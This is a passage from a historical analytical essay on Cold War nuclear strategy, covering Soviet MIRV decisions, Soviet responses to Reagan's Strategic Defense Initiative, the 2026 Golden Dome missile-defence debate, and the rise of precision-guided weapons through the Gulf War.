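The documents also give evidence about Soviet intentions. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Soviet officials fought over nuclear strategy in a dispute that participants called the "small civil war". They settled on MIRVed missiles in stronger silos, so that more warheads would survive an American attack to retaliate. They planned to have 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s and then hold the number steady, while American intelligence was forecasting about 10,000 by 1988. In 1980 they shelved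 a guided warhead that would have made their missiles much more accurate. Podvig thinks a country seeking a first-strike capability would have been unlikely to do that.

This evidence is suggestive, but weaker than the test data. Better accuracy was a main goal of the improved missiles, and Soviet engineers resumed work on a guided warhead in 1984. A force built to retaliate can also grow into one capable of a first strike. American planners had no access to the Soviet debate and could see only that the number of warheads was rising by about 500 a year.

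### Why a calculated strike is not a usable one

Even with the American estimate of accuracy, an attack would have been a huge gamble. Bunn and Tsipis began with a CEP of about 250 metres and assumed that three-quarters of Soviet missiles would work, in which case two warheads per silo would destroy 72 per cent of the Minuteman force. They then made one assumption at a time less favourable to the attacker:

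- If the CEP is 10 per cent larger, the attack destroys 66 per cent.
- If missiles are 10 per cent less reliable, it destroys 67 per cent.
- If the warheads' effective yield is 25 per cent lower, it destroys 66 per cent.
- If the silos are 20 per cent stronger, it destroys 68 per cent.
- If the first explosions damage or deflect some of the later warheads, it destroys 65 per cent.

If all of these happened together, the attack would destroy 45 per cent. With the true Soviet accuracy, it would have destroyed about 47 per cent instead of 72, even without any of the other problems.

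A nuclear explosion near the ground sucks up thousands of tons of dust and debris that can destroy warheads arriving later, an effect analysts call fratricide. A reentry vehicle arrives at about six kilometres per second, and at that speed a particle weighing a few grams can destroy it. The attacker can reduce fratricide by waiting several minutes before sending the second wave, but this gives the defender time to launch its surviving missiles, which rise slowly enough to pass through the dust safely. If the missiles that survived the first wave because attacking weapons malfunctioned escaped in that interval, and fratricide weakened the second wave, the attack would destroy only 56 per cent of the missiles in silos. The attacker could try to trap the surviving missiles in their silos by exploding further warheads overhead, but this would use still more weapons.

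Some errors would also affect many warheads at once. If the Soviets had slightly misjudged gravity along the route over the North Pole, every warhead aimed at a particular missile field might miss its target to the same side. Because the warheads would share this error, it would not average out as two thousand independent errors tend to. No country had ever fired a large salvo over that route or exposed a finished silo to a nuclear explosion.

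A prudent defender assumes that the enemy's weapons will work well, while a prudent attacker assumes that its own will work badly. The same missiles can therefore look threatening to the defender and unusable to the attacker. American officials mostly gave Congress the defender's calculation, which is the right one for deciding whether to buy protection but a poor guide to whether the Soviets would be tempted to attack.

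By 1980, silos also held only about 24 per cent of American strategic warheads, while submarine missiles carried half. Attacking bomber bases at the same time would also have been difficult because, as Glaser points out, an attack timed to be most effective against either the bombers or the ICBMs would have given warning to the other force.

The Soviet Union did not attack or obviously exploit the window of vulnerability, but this is weak evidence about whether a real window would be dangerous, because Soviet planners had their own test results and knew that their missiles were less accurate than the Americans feared.

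### Did the balance worry leaders?

The Soviet Union had better reason to worry. It kept about 75 per cent of its strategic warheads on ICBMs, and its silos were much weaker than American intelligence believed. In 1979, about 40 per cent of the silos could withstand no more than 150 psi. Podvig estimates that around 300 Soviet ICBMs would have survived an American first strike, fewer than half the number in American estimates. Green adds that Soviet missile submarines were easier to find than outsiders knew at the time, and Glaser accepts the point.

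Soviet leaders responded by strengthening silos, building early-warning radars and satellites, and developing missiles that could be fired within three minutes of a nearby nuclear explosion. From 1985 they deployed the Topol, a single-warhead missile carried on a truck. Mobile missiles improve crisis stability because their owner does not have to fire quickly. A force that depends on launching while under attack weakens it, because commanders have only minutes to decide whether a warning is real.

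This supports Green's claim that the balance was delicate enough to concern governments. It also makes American policy look more rational than critics have allowed. The United States was good at accuracy, submarine-hunting and intelligence, so it competed in those areas and used arms control to limit the Soviet advantage in numbers. Vipin Narang, another reviewer in Talmadge and colleagues' roundtable, accepts this account. He argues that even a government with a secure arsenal has reason to keep investing, because a force that can survive an attack now may later become vulnerable.

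Glaser objects that few American leaders in Green's documents argued that accurate missiles would let the United States escape serious retaliation. Leaders usually said that the weapons would cover more Soviet targets or preserve a technological lead. In the mid-1970s, top officials even said that the vulnerability of their own ICBMs was not a serious problem. Fiona Cunningham asks how a better arsenal was supposed to win a crisis if the Soviets could still destroy American cities, and finds that the people who bought the weapons gave no clear answer.

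Green argues convincingly that leaders cared about the nuclear balance, since they spent money on it and bargained over it for two decades. The evidence that it would have changed what they did in a crisis is much weaker. Green himself finds that both countries remained able to destroy each other throughout the Cold War. MIRVs therefore damaged arms-race stability more than they damaged deterrence.

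### START and the present

Arms control eventually reduced the danger from MIRVs, though unevenly. The START I treaty of 1991 cut the Soviet force of heavy ICBMs from 308 to 154 and limited each side to 4,900 ballistic missile warheads. Many scholars regard the treaty as a shared effort to make a first strike less attractive. In *Negotiating Primacy*, Cameron (2025) argues that the United States instead used the language of stability to shift the balance in its favour.

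The treaty's terms support Cameron's argument. The treaty cut Soviet silo-based missiles most deeply but left the United States free to deploy the accurate Trident II. It counted each American B-52 bomber as ten cruise missiles, although the aircraft could carry twenty, and it left sea-launched cruise missiles outside its limits. An internal Soviet analysis projected that the Americans could deploy 8,336 warheads and the Soviets 7,380 under a nominal limit of 6,000 each. American officials also wanted to ban mobile ICBMs, partly because they had no effective way to target them, even though the usual theory is that being hard to target makes such missiles stabilising.

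But a one-sided treaty can still improve stability. Heavy ICBMs were the Soviet weapons best suited to attacking silos and were also tempting targets, so removing half of them gave each side less reason to strike first. The Soviets also kept their mobile missiles. Cameron's evidence is strongest on American motives and leaves open whether the treaty made the Soviet Union less secure than unlimited competition with a richer rival would have.

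The United States later reduced its land-based missiles to one warhead each. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* links this change to New START, a 2010 treaty with Russia that limited deployed warheads. American submarine missiles still carry several warheads each. New START expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) describes a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months.

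The US Air Force says it could again load Minuteman missiles with several warheads each if ordered to, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. Some of the missiles would need new buses, and the time and cost are unclear. The warheads already exist, since the United States has about 3,700 in its military stockpile and deploys about 1,770 of them, according to estimates in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026).

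Russia has kept MIRVs on its land-based missiles. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists 40 old heavy missiles with ten warheads each and 204 newer Yars missiles with about three each. Together they account for more than 1,000 of the roughly 1,090 warheads that Russian ICBMs can carry. Most of the Yars are mobile, which makes them harder to target than the Soviet missiles of the 1970s. Russia also plans to deploy the Sarmat, a new silo-based missile that may carry ten warheads.

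China adopted MIRVs much later. The US Defense Department reported in 2015 that some of China's silo-based DF-5 missiles carried them, and China has since fielded the DF-41, a newer ICBM that can also carry several warheads. Its arsenal is still far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. *World nuclear forces*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that those two countries held about 83 per cent of the warheads in the world's military stockpiles in January 2026. For a country with fewer missiles, MIRVs are a cheap way to make sure that some warheads reach their targets when it retaliates after an attack, but they also put more of its deterrent in each silo that an enemy might hit first.

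## Soviet documents on the response to the Strategic Defense Initiative

In a television address on 23 March 1983, President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He wanted the United States to be able to destroy Soviet missiles in flight. No weapon existed that could do this, so the Soviet government had to respond to a research plan. Papers kept by one Moscow official give an unusually full record of its response.

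### What Reagan proposed and what the programme built

Reagan did not describe a design. That summer a government panel, the Fletcher Study, drew up a five-year, $25 billion research plan, after which a president could decide whether to build anything. Reagan formally established the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in January 1984.

SDI research covered interceptors that would collide with missiles and directed-energy weapons that would destroy them with beams. Gerold Yonas led the panel's work on beams and became SDI's first chief scientist. The candidate beam weapons included orbiting chemical lasers, neutral particle beams and ground-based lasers. In *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, Yonas recalls that all of them needed many advances in science and technology. The physicist Edward Teller promoted an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, which Reagan's science adviser later called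 "a pack of lies".

The programme produced experiments but no deployed weapon. In Yonas's view, it had few if any technical achievements by 1986 that could have set off an arms race. The Clinton administration closed it in 1993. The Soviet Union had its first warning of the shield on the day of the speech, but the United States never demonstrated or deployed it, so the period in which the Soviet Union would have been vulnerable never began.

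### The Kataev papers

Vitalii Kataev, the source of the Soviet figures on missile accuracy, held his advisory post from 1974 to 1990. His collection contains copies of official documents and notes he took at the time. Podvig used it in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017) to reconstruct which programmes the Soviet government approved, when, and on what schedule.

The papers are weaker evidence of what Soviet leaders believed, because they come from the staff who supervised the weapons industry. They are also poor evidence of cost. Podvig considers estimates of Soviet military spending very unreliable and judges the size of a programme by whether engineers built and flew anything. The end of a project can also be hard to date, because Soviet officials rarely cancelled projects formally and usually let them run out of money and support.

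Some of Podvig's conclusions depend on interviews. For example, he relies mainly on a 2002 interview with a participant and a 1986 memo for the findings of the first official Soviet study of SDI. Other conclusions depend on a lack of evidence. He finds no sign that the leadership ever considered trading its missiles for limits on SDI, but another archive could still contain one.

### The first two years

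Soviet leaders immediately accused the United States of trying to take away their ability to retaliate. Although Reagan had described a defence, an imperfect defence helps the side that strikes first. In the earlier example, each side had 400 missiles and needed 100 to retaliate. If one side adds 150 interceptors that can each stop one missile, and its enemy attacks first with everything, 250 missiles get through. If the defended side attacks first and destroys half the enemy's missiles, only 50 of the remaining 200 get through, fewer than the 100 needed to deter. American intelligence agencies reasoned the same way about Soviet defences, which they thought Moscow would value mainly against a weakened American retaliation.

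This looked worse because the United States was at the same time building more accurate missiles and was about to deploy others in Europe that could reach Soviet territory at very short notice.

Soviet officials also feared that American missile defences could be used as offensive weapons, a concern that American officials were slow to notice. Soviet diplomats spoke of "space-strike weapons", and Westwick (2008) argues in *The strategic offense initiative?* that they meant the term literally. A laser strong enough to destroy a rising missile might also hit targets on the ground, almost without warning. In 1985 two American analysts, Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, calculated that lasers powerful enough for missile defence could burn cities within minutes. Scientists who briefed the State Department the next year agreed that such attacks were feasible but thought nuclear weapons would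 be far more effective.

Despite the alarm, the Soviet Union did little at first. In August 1983 it proposed a treaty banning weapons in space and stopped testing its own anti-satellite weapons, but both moves continued earlier policy. The Military Industrial Commission, which coordinated weapons development, had about twenty meetings planned for that summer and early autumn, none of them about SDI. Podvig describes no change in the alert level of Soviet forces.

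Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks in late 1983 over the American missiles in Europe and agreed a year later to return. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, gave SDI some of the credit for their return. Podvig disagrees, because Soviet positions on long-range missiles and missiles in Europe hardly changed between 1983 and the resumption of talks. Moscow should have offered something in exchange if its main aim had been to stop SDI.

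Soviet industry reacted faster to weapons that had been flight-tested. In November 1984 the government approved Kontakt, an anti-satellite rocket to be launched from a fighter aircraft, two weeks after the second American test of a similar weapon, which was not part of SDI.

Soon after Reagan's speech, the Military Industrial Commission also asked a group of scientists, officers and industry representatives to assess directed-energy weapons. Evgeny Velikhov, a plasma physicist, chaired the group, which concluded that even prototypes were unlikely to be deployed before about 2000. Soviet engineers had already worked on a large laser for missile defence, but abandoned the project in 1978 because the laser could not destroy warheads.

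By Velikhov's date, the American weapon was some seventeen years away, and the United States could still retaliate with thousands of warheads, so the Soviet Union had very little reason to launch a preventive attack.

### The defence industry's programme

Despite the commission's doubts, the Soviet defence industry asked for its own programme. On 15 July 1985 the government approved two large research packages but did not commit to deploying anything. The research was intended to create, by 1995, a technical base for a layered missile defence in case the country needed one.

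The first package, D-20, covered ground-based defences. Its core was the A-135 system around Moscow, which the government had first approved in 1978. It also included short-range systems to protect missile silos. One of these, Sambo, would apparently have used metal rods to destroy warheads just before they struck.

The second, SK-1000, covered space. Two of its anti-satellite weapons, the Skif laser and the Kaskad interceptor, dated from the 1970s. SK-1000 added space mines and Naryad-V, an interceptor that existing ICBMs would carry into orbit. The ministry in charge also included almost every other Soviet space project in SK-1000, among them the Mir space station, the Energiya heavy rocket and the Buran shuttle. Podvig thinks it did this because the anti-SDI label made funding easier to get.

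Very few of the projects on the list were new, and most of the research never went beyond paper, although an American who saw the whole list might have concluded that SDI had provoked a huge Soviet build-up.

### Reykjavik

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, was told in briefings quoted by Yonas that the Soviet Union was four to five years behind in research on space-based defences, and that the Americans aimed to let through at most one missile in a thousand. According to Velikhov's memoirs, Soviet negotiators and military experts were convinced that the United States would deploy weapons in space by 1990. Gorbachev was less calm than the Soviet scientists, who were fairly calm. This was roughly the reverse of Washington in 1957, when Eisenhower was calmer than the public.

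In March 1986 Gorbachev asked his advisers whether they should be so afraid of SDI, and said they should overcome their obsession with it.

Gorbachev met Reagan in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. They came close to agreeing to halve their long-range nuclear forces within five years, and on the last afternoon both said they would be willing to eliminate all nuclear weapons. But Gorbachev insisted that the United States confine SDI research and testing to laboratories for ten years. Reagan refused, and Gorbachev withdrew his offers.

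Reagan and Gorbachev's argument over SDI was a commitment problem of the kind Fearon describes. Reagan assured Gorbachev that SDI was not for attacking targets on the ground and offered to share the finished technology. Gorbachev replied that the Americans would not even share milking machines. He had already told Reagan in a letter of June 1985 that neither side could rely on assurances of good intentions and that governments judge a weapon by its capabilities.

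Podvig (2013) suggests that Gorbachev also sought an American concession on SDI because it would help him restrain his own defence industry. He wanted to cut nuclear weapons, but the industry told him that this was impossible while SDI continued, and it was using SDI to get its own projects approved. This explanation fits the industry's behaviour well, although the best evidence would be a record of Gorbachev giving this reason.

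### The launch of Skif-DM

By the autumn of 1986 Soviet engineers had almost finished Skif-DM, an 80-ton test version of the laser weapon. They had begun it as a mock-up so that they could launch it early, then added a radar, a low-power aiming laser, and targets for the spacecraft to release and track, but no laser that could destroy a satellite.

This spacecraft was embarrassing after the Reykjavik summit because Gorbachev was asking the Americans not to test weapons in space. In February 1987 the commission in charge of the flight cancelled the tracking experiments. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, approved the launch at the last moment.

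The Energiya rocket worked on 15 May 1987, but the Skif-DM spacecraft was pointing the wrong way when it fired its engines to enter orbit, and it fell into the Pacific. Podvig blames a software error, and Westwick blames a faulty sensor. A success would probably have harmed Soviet diplomacy more than the failure did. By September all work on the next spacecraft had stopped.

### How to defeat a missile defence

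Two days after the Reykjavik summit, the Politburo asked for faster work on countermeasures to American missile defences. Officials presented two programmes in July 1987. Protivodeystviye ("counteraction") was meant to help missiles get past the defences, and Kontseptsiya-R was meant to attack the satellites on which the defences depended. Some of this work dated from 1984 or earlier.

The most valuable time to hit a missile is its boost phase, while the main rocket burns. It is hot and easy to see, and it has not yet released its warheads, so one interception can stop ten of them. Soviet engineers therefore studied engines that would finish sooner. Take an interceptor in orbit that flies at 6 kilometres per second. If a missile burns for three minutes and the defender needs one minute to detect it and decide to fire, the interceptor has two minutes and can reach 720 kilometres. Satellites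 keep moving, so if the defender spreads them evenly around the globe, only about one in 310 is that close to a given launch site at any moment. If the missile burns for two minutes, the reach halves, and only one in 1,250 is close enough. Cutting the burn by a third makes the defender put four times as many interceptors in orbit. (Better orbits improve the odds at the latitudes of the missile fields, but the fourfold penalty remains.)

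A laser has to heat one spot on a missile until that spot fails. Rotating the missile spreads the heat around its body and reduces the effect on any one spot by a factor of three or more. A heat-absorbing coating gives further protection. Soviet designers also considered replacing a heavy missile's single second stage with eight, so that the defence would face eight targets while the engines were still burning.

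After the boost phase, warheads coast through space for about twenty minutes. A light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead because there is no air to slow it. If a missile releases nine balloons with each warhead and the defender cannot tell them apart, it needs ten interceptors for every warhead. The atmosphere strips the balloons away on re-entry, but by then the defender has only a minute or so left.

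A gliding warhead avoids much of this coasting flight by dropping back into the upper atmosphere early and covering most of the distance there, where it can turn. Interceptors built for the vacuum of space cannot follow it, ground radars detect it later because it flies lower, and the defender cannot calculate its position several minutes ahead.

The attacker can also shoot at the defence. Satellites follow predictable orbits and are hard to armour, and losing a few sensors might blind the whole system. But Soviet engineers estimated that a Naryad-V interceptor would take between half an hour and seven hours to reach its target, so an attack on satellites would have given plenty of warning of a nuclear attack. Both sides would have had reason to fear the first shots in orbit during a crisis.

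### Why the attacker could spend less

The cost-exchange ratio favoured the attacker, because most of these measures cost less than the defender would have to spend to counter them. In the example above, ten extra missiles at one site, all launched together, would require more than 3,000 extra interceptors in orbit. The defender would spend less than the attacker only if an interceptor cost less than a three-hundredth of the price of a missile. In February 1985 Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms control advisers, said that the United States should deploy a defence only if adding to it would cost less than the enemy's measures to overcome it, but nobody ever showed that SDI could meet this condition.

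Soviet officials estimated that Kontseptsiya-R would cost about 5 per cent as much as D-20 and less than 1 per cent as much as SK-1000. In his 2013 article Podvig applied the 5 per cent to all the countermeasures, but the later paper gives figures only for the anti-satellite programme. The comparison with D-20 is fairer, because SK-1000 included a space station and a shuttle that the Soviet Union was building anyway. The countermeasures were probably much cheaper than copying SDI, but these figures are not enough to work out how much cheaper.

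The Soviet Union did not put any of the Protivodeystviye measures into service. They were meant for use if arms talks failed or the United States left the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Soviet factories were in the middle of producing a new generation of missiles, and the next was not due until the mid-1990s. Because an American missile shield was also many years away, the government could wait to see whether it needed the measures.

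### Did SDI help end the Cold War?

The historian John Lewis Gaddis thought that SDI may have been the most effective American policy in promoting Soviet reform and that it "may well have pushed them over the edge". On this view, SDI convinced Soviet leaders that they could not afford or win a race in advanced technology, so they reformed their economy and accepted American terms.

The best evidence that SDI worried the Soviet leadership is a remark Gorbachev made before he left for Reykjavik. He said the Soviet Union would lose a new stage of the arms race because it was "already at the limit of our possibilities". He then spent much of the summit trying to stop SDI.

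Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, another physicist who advised Gorbachev, dismissed the theory in interviews in 1993, and Sagdeev called it nonsense. Both had some personal interest, because they had told their government all along that SDI would not work. Podvig's objections are stronger. He argues that the expensive Soviet projects were older than SDI, that most of the others stayed on paper, and that meetings on defence policy gave little attention to wasteful military spending until about 1988, after the main decisions on SDI.

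This is good evidence against the claim that SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union. It is weaker evidence on whether the prospect of a race frightened Gorbachev, since he could have feared the cost without paying it. Podvig is inconsistent on this point. In 2013 he put the cost of the arms race very far down the list of Soviet concerns at Reykjavik, but in 2017 he wrote that leaders were extremely concerned about the burden of military spending. Gorbachev's remark supports the later account. SDI probably added to Soviet leaders' existing worries about their economy, but the evidence that it caused their reforms is weak.

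Podvig thinks SDI delayed arms control. Moscow would not cut its offensive forces while American defences remained unlimited, and at Reykjavik this refusal prevented very large reductions. In February 1987 Gorbachev separated the talks on intermediate-range missiles from the dispute over SDI, and in December he and Reagan signed a treaty eliminating those missiles. At their December summit Gorbachev told Reagan that he thought SDI was a waste of money but that the Americans could go ahead if they wished.

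Podvig argues that Gorbachev changed his mind because the countermeasure plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to proceed. That may explain what Gorbachev said in December, but he had separated the talks five months before officials presented the plans. Other accounts credit the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had just returned from internal exile and publicly criticised the link between SDI and arms cuts. Westwick doubts that one man could have changed the policy and gives more weight to Gorbachev's growing control over the military and party. He also points out that the Soviets kept long-range missile cuts tied to SDI until 1989.

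The argument that SDI delayed arms control agreements is strongest for the intermediate-range treaty, which the two sides completed within a year of separating it from the dispute over SDI. The argument is weaker for Reykjavik, because Gorbachev made his offers there partly to obtain limits on SDI and might have offered less if the program had not existed.

### What survived

| Soviet project | Approved or begun | What became of it |
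|---|---|---|
| Skif, laser in orbit | 1976 | Test craft lost in May 1987, work stopped by September |
| A-135, Moscow missile defence | 1978 | Trial service from 1989, interceptors in place by 1992 |
| Kontakt, anti-satellite rocket on a fighter | November 1984 | The interceptor never flew |
| IS-MU, improved ground-launched anti-satellite weapon | By 1984 | In service from April 1991 to August 1993 |
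| Naryad-V, anti-satellite weapon on an ICBM | July 1985 | One suborbital test in November 1990 |
| Albatros, missile with a gliding warhead | February 1987 | Missile cancelled in 1989, glider kept |

The exotic weapons mostly disappeared. Naryad-V's upper stage became a commercial space booster. Work on the missile for Albatros led to a new single-warhead ICBM, the Topol-M, which Russia first deployed in silos in 1997 and on trucks in 2006.

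Albatros came about partly because one design bureau, NPO Mashinostroyeniya, had no new ICBM to work on and offered the glider as another way to beat SDI. The bureau kept the glider when the missile was cancelled and flew it twice in 1990 and again in 1991 and 1992. Russia tested it once more in February 2004, this time as a response to the missile defences that President George W. Bush was planning. The work continued as Project 4202, and the first gliders entered service at the end of 2019 under the name Avangard. The weapon is in service even though the American shield that the bureau had in mind in 1987 was never built. This is roughly the opposite of what SDI's supporters expected when they argued that a defence would discourage the Soviets from investing in missiles.

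### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence of the United States against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. The programme, now called Golden Dome, is to include interceptors in orbit. Trump put the price at $175 billion and expected the whole system to be working before his term ends in January 2029, according to AP (2026).

The present plan is slower and, at first, narrower. In September 2026 its director, General Michael Guetlein, said the priority was defence against attacks by "rogue" states and surprise strikes on the American leadership, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first stage will link existing weapons and sensors by 2028, and the second will add newer technology by 2035. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for the orbital interceptors,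 and flight tests are due from 2027. On 5 December Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a live-fire test of parts of the command system but gave few details.

Funding for Golden Dome is less certain. Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025, but Senate appropriators have objected to the Pentagon's reliance on one-off funding and proposed $9.4 billion in regular funds, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

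Guetlein expects his design to cost $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a different system, one able to do what the executive order describes, would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty. Interceptors in orbit account for about 70 per cent of the CBO system's equipment cost, as one would expect, since satellites keep moving out of range and many are needed. *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (Scoles, 2026) describes a constellation that companies are competing to build but that does not yet exist. The CBO concluded that even the $1.2 trillion system could not stop a full attack by Russia or China, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump’s ‘Golden Dome’ missile defense plan could cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). The cost-exchange ratio still appears to favour the attacker, although some people hope that AI will reverse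 it.

Russian officials object to Golden Dome in much the same terms that Soviet officials used about SDI. RIA Novosti's *США планируют развернуть в космосе средства поражения, заявили в МИД* (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 Konstantin Vorontsov, a foreign ministry arms control official, told a United Nations committee that the project would soon put weapons in space and let the United States use or threaten force in, from and against space. In early December ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova called for a binding treaty against weapons in space, as the Soviet Union had in August 1983. She also denied Western reports that Russia was about to launch a spacecraft with a nuclear warhead, and accused Washington of using them to justify Golden Dome, according to Guancha's *“美国已在太空测试武器”，俄方发出强烈警告* (2026).

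In May 2025, China and Russia issued a joint statement that called the plan deeply destabilising, and China's foreign ministry urged the United States to abandon it. China has more reason than Russia to worry about a limited shield because it has fewer long-range missiles. Interceptors that could stop a few dozen warheads would hardly affect a Russian retaliation with hundreds, but they might stop much of what China had left after an American first strike.

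## Precision-guided weapons in military writing and in combat

Unlike Reagan's missile shield, which alarmed Soviet leaders although nobody ever built it, guided bombs existed for decades before they alarmed anyone. In September 1943 German aircraft sank the Italian battleship *Roma* with radio-guided bombs. But *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* (Watts, 2007) recounts that the US Air Force did not put guided weapons at the centre of its plans for attacking ground targets until after the Gulf War of 1991. By then Soviet officers had been writing for more than ten years about what such weapons could do when combined with radars and computers.

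### The reconnaissance-strike complex

A precision-guided weapon is useful only if its user knows where the target is, so Soviet officers wrote about the whole system, which they called a reconnaissance-strike complex. CSBA's *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs* lists its parts as wide-area sensors, automated command and control, and missiles carrying small guided munitions.

Suppose a column of tanks is moving up 100 kilometres behind the front. An aircraft's radar detects the moving vehicles and sends their position to a command centre. Computers there match the target to a missile unit, which fires at the place where the column should be when the missile arrives. The missile releases its submunitions above the column, and each one searches for a tank. In 1985 a Soviet general, I. Vorob'yev, thought an American complex of this kind would need six to ten minutes to find and destroy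 a target. He recalled that a Soviet battalion in the Second World War often had three or four days to prepare an attack.

If the radar, the data link or the command centre fails, the missile has nothing to aim at.

### Laser-guided bombs over Vietnam

American crews first tried laser-guided bombs in combat in 1968. An airman points a laser at the target, a sensor in the bomb's nose detects the reflected light, and the bomb steers towards it. From February 1972 to February 1973 American aircraft dropped more than 10,500 laser-guided bombs in Southeast Asia, and about 48 per cent hit the target directly. Watts puts their circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half the bombs land, at 10 to 15 feet. Crews who dive-bombed heavily defended targets in North Vietnam with ordinary bombs between 1965 and 1968 had a CEP of about 500 feet.

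A bomb has to land within three or four metres of its aim point to reliably break open a hardened aircraft shelter. By the formula used earlier for missile silos, an unguided bomb with a CEP of 500 feet has about a 1 in 2,100 chance of landing within four metres, compared with a 1 in 2 chance for a guided bomb with a CEP of four metres.

In May 1972, laser-guided bombs brought down the Thanh Hoa and Paul Doumer bridges, which North Vietnam needed to supply its invasion of the South. The Air Force had only six laser pods that let crews use the bombs with reasonable safety over heavily defended areas, so it reorganised its daylight raids around those pods.

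RAND analysts called the results "spectacularly good", but almost two decades passed before the Air Force fully acted on them. Watts mainly blames the beliefs of fighter pilots, who prized their own skill at dive-bombing. The Air Force also had better reasons for caution. Laser guidance needs clear air, and Europe, where the Air Force expected its most important war, is often cloudy. Other guided weapons had done badly in Vietnam. The Sparrow air-to-air missile, full of vacuum tubes and hand-soldered parts, destroyed its target less than 10 per cent of the time. It became reliable only after its makers switched to solid-state electronics in 1976.

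### What Assault Breaker showed

American planners became more interested in precision-guided weapons after the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. Egyptian infantry destroyed Israeli tanks with portable guided missiles, and Soviet-made air defences shot down many Israeli aircraft. According to War on the Rocks' *The Cold War Offset Strategy*, the two sides lost more tanks and artillery than the US Army then had in Europe. NATO expected Soviet armies to attack in successive waves, or echelons, and feared it would have to use nuclear weapons early to stop them.

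Wohlstetter, who had earlier studied the vulnerability of bombers, drafted the summary of a 1975 Pentagon study that considered whether conventional weapons with "near zero miss" could replace massive nuclear destruction. In 1978 William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, started the Assault Breaker programme to test the idea. It was run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), successor to the agency Eisenhower's administration had created after Sputnik.

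Tests of the components began in 1979. In a demonstration that War on the Rocks dates to late 1981, engineers combined a radar that tracked moving targets with missiles and submunitions to attack tanks ninety miles away. The demonstration proved that the parts could work together, but only on a small scale and at an American test range. An enemy army would have jammed the radar, fired at the aircraft carrying it and tried to hide its tanks. In 1981 GAO, the agency that audits federal programmes for Congress, urged the secretary of defense to make sure, before deciding on full-scale development, that the planned tests would be enough to show the concept was feasible.

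In November 1984 NATO adopted Follow-on Forces Attack (FOFA), a plan to strike the later Soviet echelons before they reached the front. But the alliance still lacked suitable ground-launched missiles and could not reliably find moving vehicles at night or through cloud. DARPA's *Assault Breaker* credits the programme of the same name with laying the foundations for the JSTARS radar aircraft and a long-range Army missile. The Army first used the aircraft and missile together in 1991, about a decade after the programme's demonstration, when it fired 32 of the missiles.

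### What Soviet officers expected

Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov was chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984. In a newspaper interview in May 1984, he said that new conventional weapons would become at least ten times more destructive, bringing their effects closer to those of weapons of mass destruction.

Ogarkov had reached this view partly by thinking about nuclear weapons. *Marshal Ogarkov and the New Revolution in Soviet Military Affairs* (FitzGerald, 1987) collects his writings and those of other officers. Ogarkov argued that there were now too many nuclear missiles, of too many kinds, for either side to destroy the other's in one strike, so any attacker would suffer unacceptable retaliation. He also thought that keeping a nuclear war limited was a fantasy. If nuclear weapons could only deter nuclear attack, conventional weapons might decide a war in Europe. Other Soviet officers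 expected accurate conventional missiles to replace nuclear weapons for tasks such as destroying airfields and command posts, without contaminating the ground their own troops had to cross.

Ogarkov lost his post in September 1984. FitzGerald found no evidence of a dispute over new conventional technology, though many Western analysts thought Ogarkov had been removed for pressing too hard for it. Ogarkov's successor and the defence minister wrote about it in much the same terms as he had.

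Wohlstetter's study came before most of the Soviet writing on the change, and Soviet officers were responding to American projects, so the common claim that Soviet theorists understood it before the Americans did is only partly true. But they took the idea further than the US Air Force did. Andrew Marshall, who directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, recalled that the Soviet General Staff discussed the threat in its classified journal in the late 1970s and held exercises in which NATO had weapons like Assault Breaker. Marshall's recollection dates from 2006, though he had followed Soviet military thought closely for decades.

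Open Soviet writing needs careful reading because officers often described their own ideas as if they were American plans, and some articles were propaganda meant to turn Europeans against NATO's Follow-on Forces Attack (FOFA) concept. Such writing can show what officers were thinking about and when, but not whether a weapon would work or whether the Soviet state could build it.

*Soviet Responses to FOFA*, a chapter in a 1987 study for the US Congress, uses the same kind of evidence to assess what the Soviets might do. Some of its findings suggest that NATO's new weapons would strengthen deterrence, and others suggest that they would weaken it. If NATO could attack roads and railways deep in the rear, Soviet commanders would have to bring their forces forward before a war, which would give NATO clearer warning. But Soviet officers also wrote that they would need to destroy the new weapons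 before NATO could use them, which would weaken crisis stability. A Soviet commentator added that nobody could distinguish a conventional cruise missile from a nuclear one, so the Soviet Union would have to answer with nuclear weapons. He had an interest in frightening the public in NATO countries, but he was right that the missiles could not be told apart.

Another Soviet analyst warned in 1985 that NATO's plan could ruin talks on reducing conventional forces in Europe, but in November 1990 NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed a treaty limiting tanks, artillery and aircraft there.

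### The Gulf War

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition began bombing Iraqi forces on 17 January 1991. The ground war that followed lasted a hundred hours. The Project on Defense Alternatives, an American research group, compared what it took in different wars to hit a 6,000-square-foot target with a 2,000-pound bomb.

| War | Bombs | Aircraft sorties |
|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 9,000 | 1,500 |
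| Vietnam | 176 | 44 |
| Gulf War, unguided | 30 | 8 |
| Gulf War, laser-guided | 1 | 1 |

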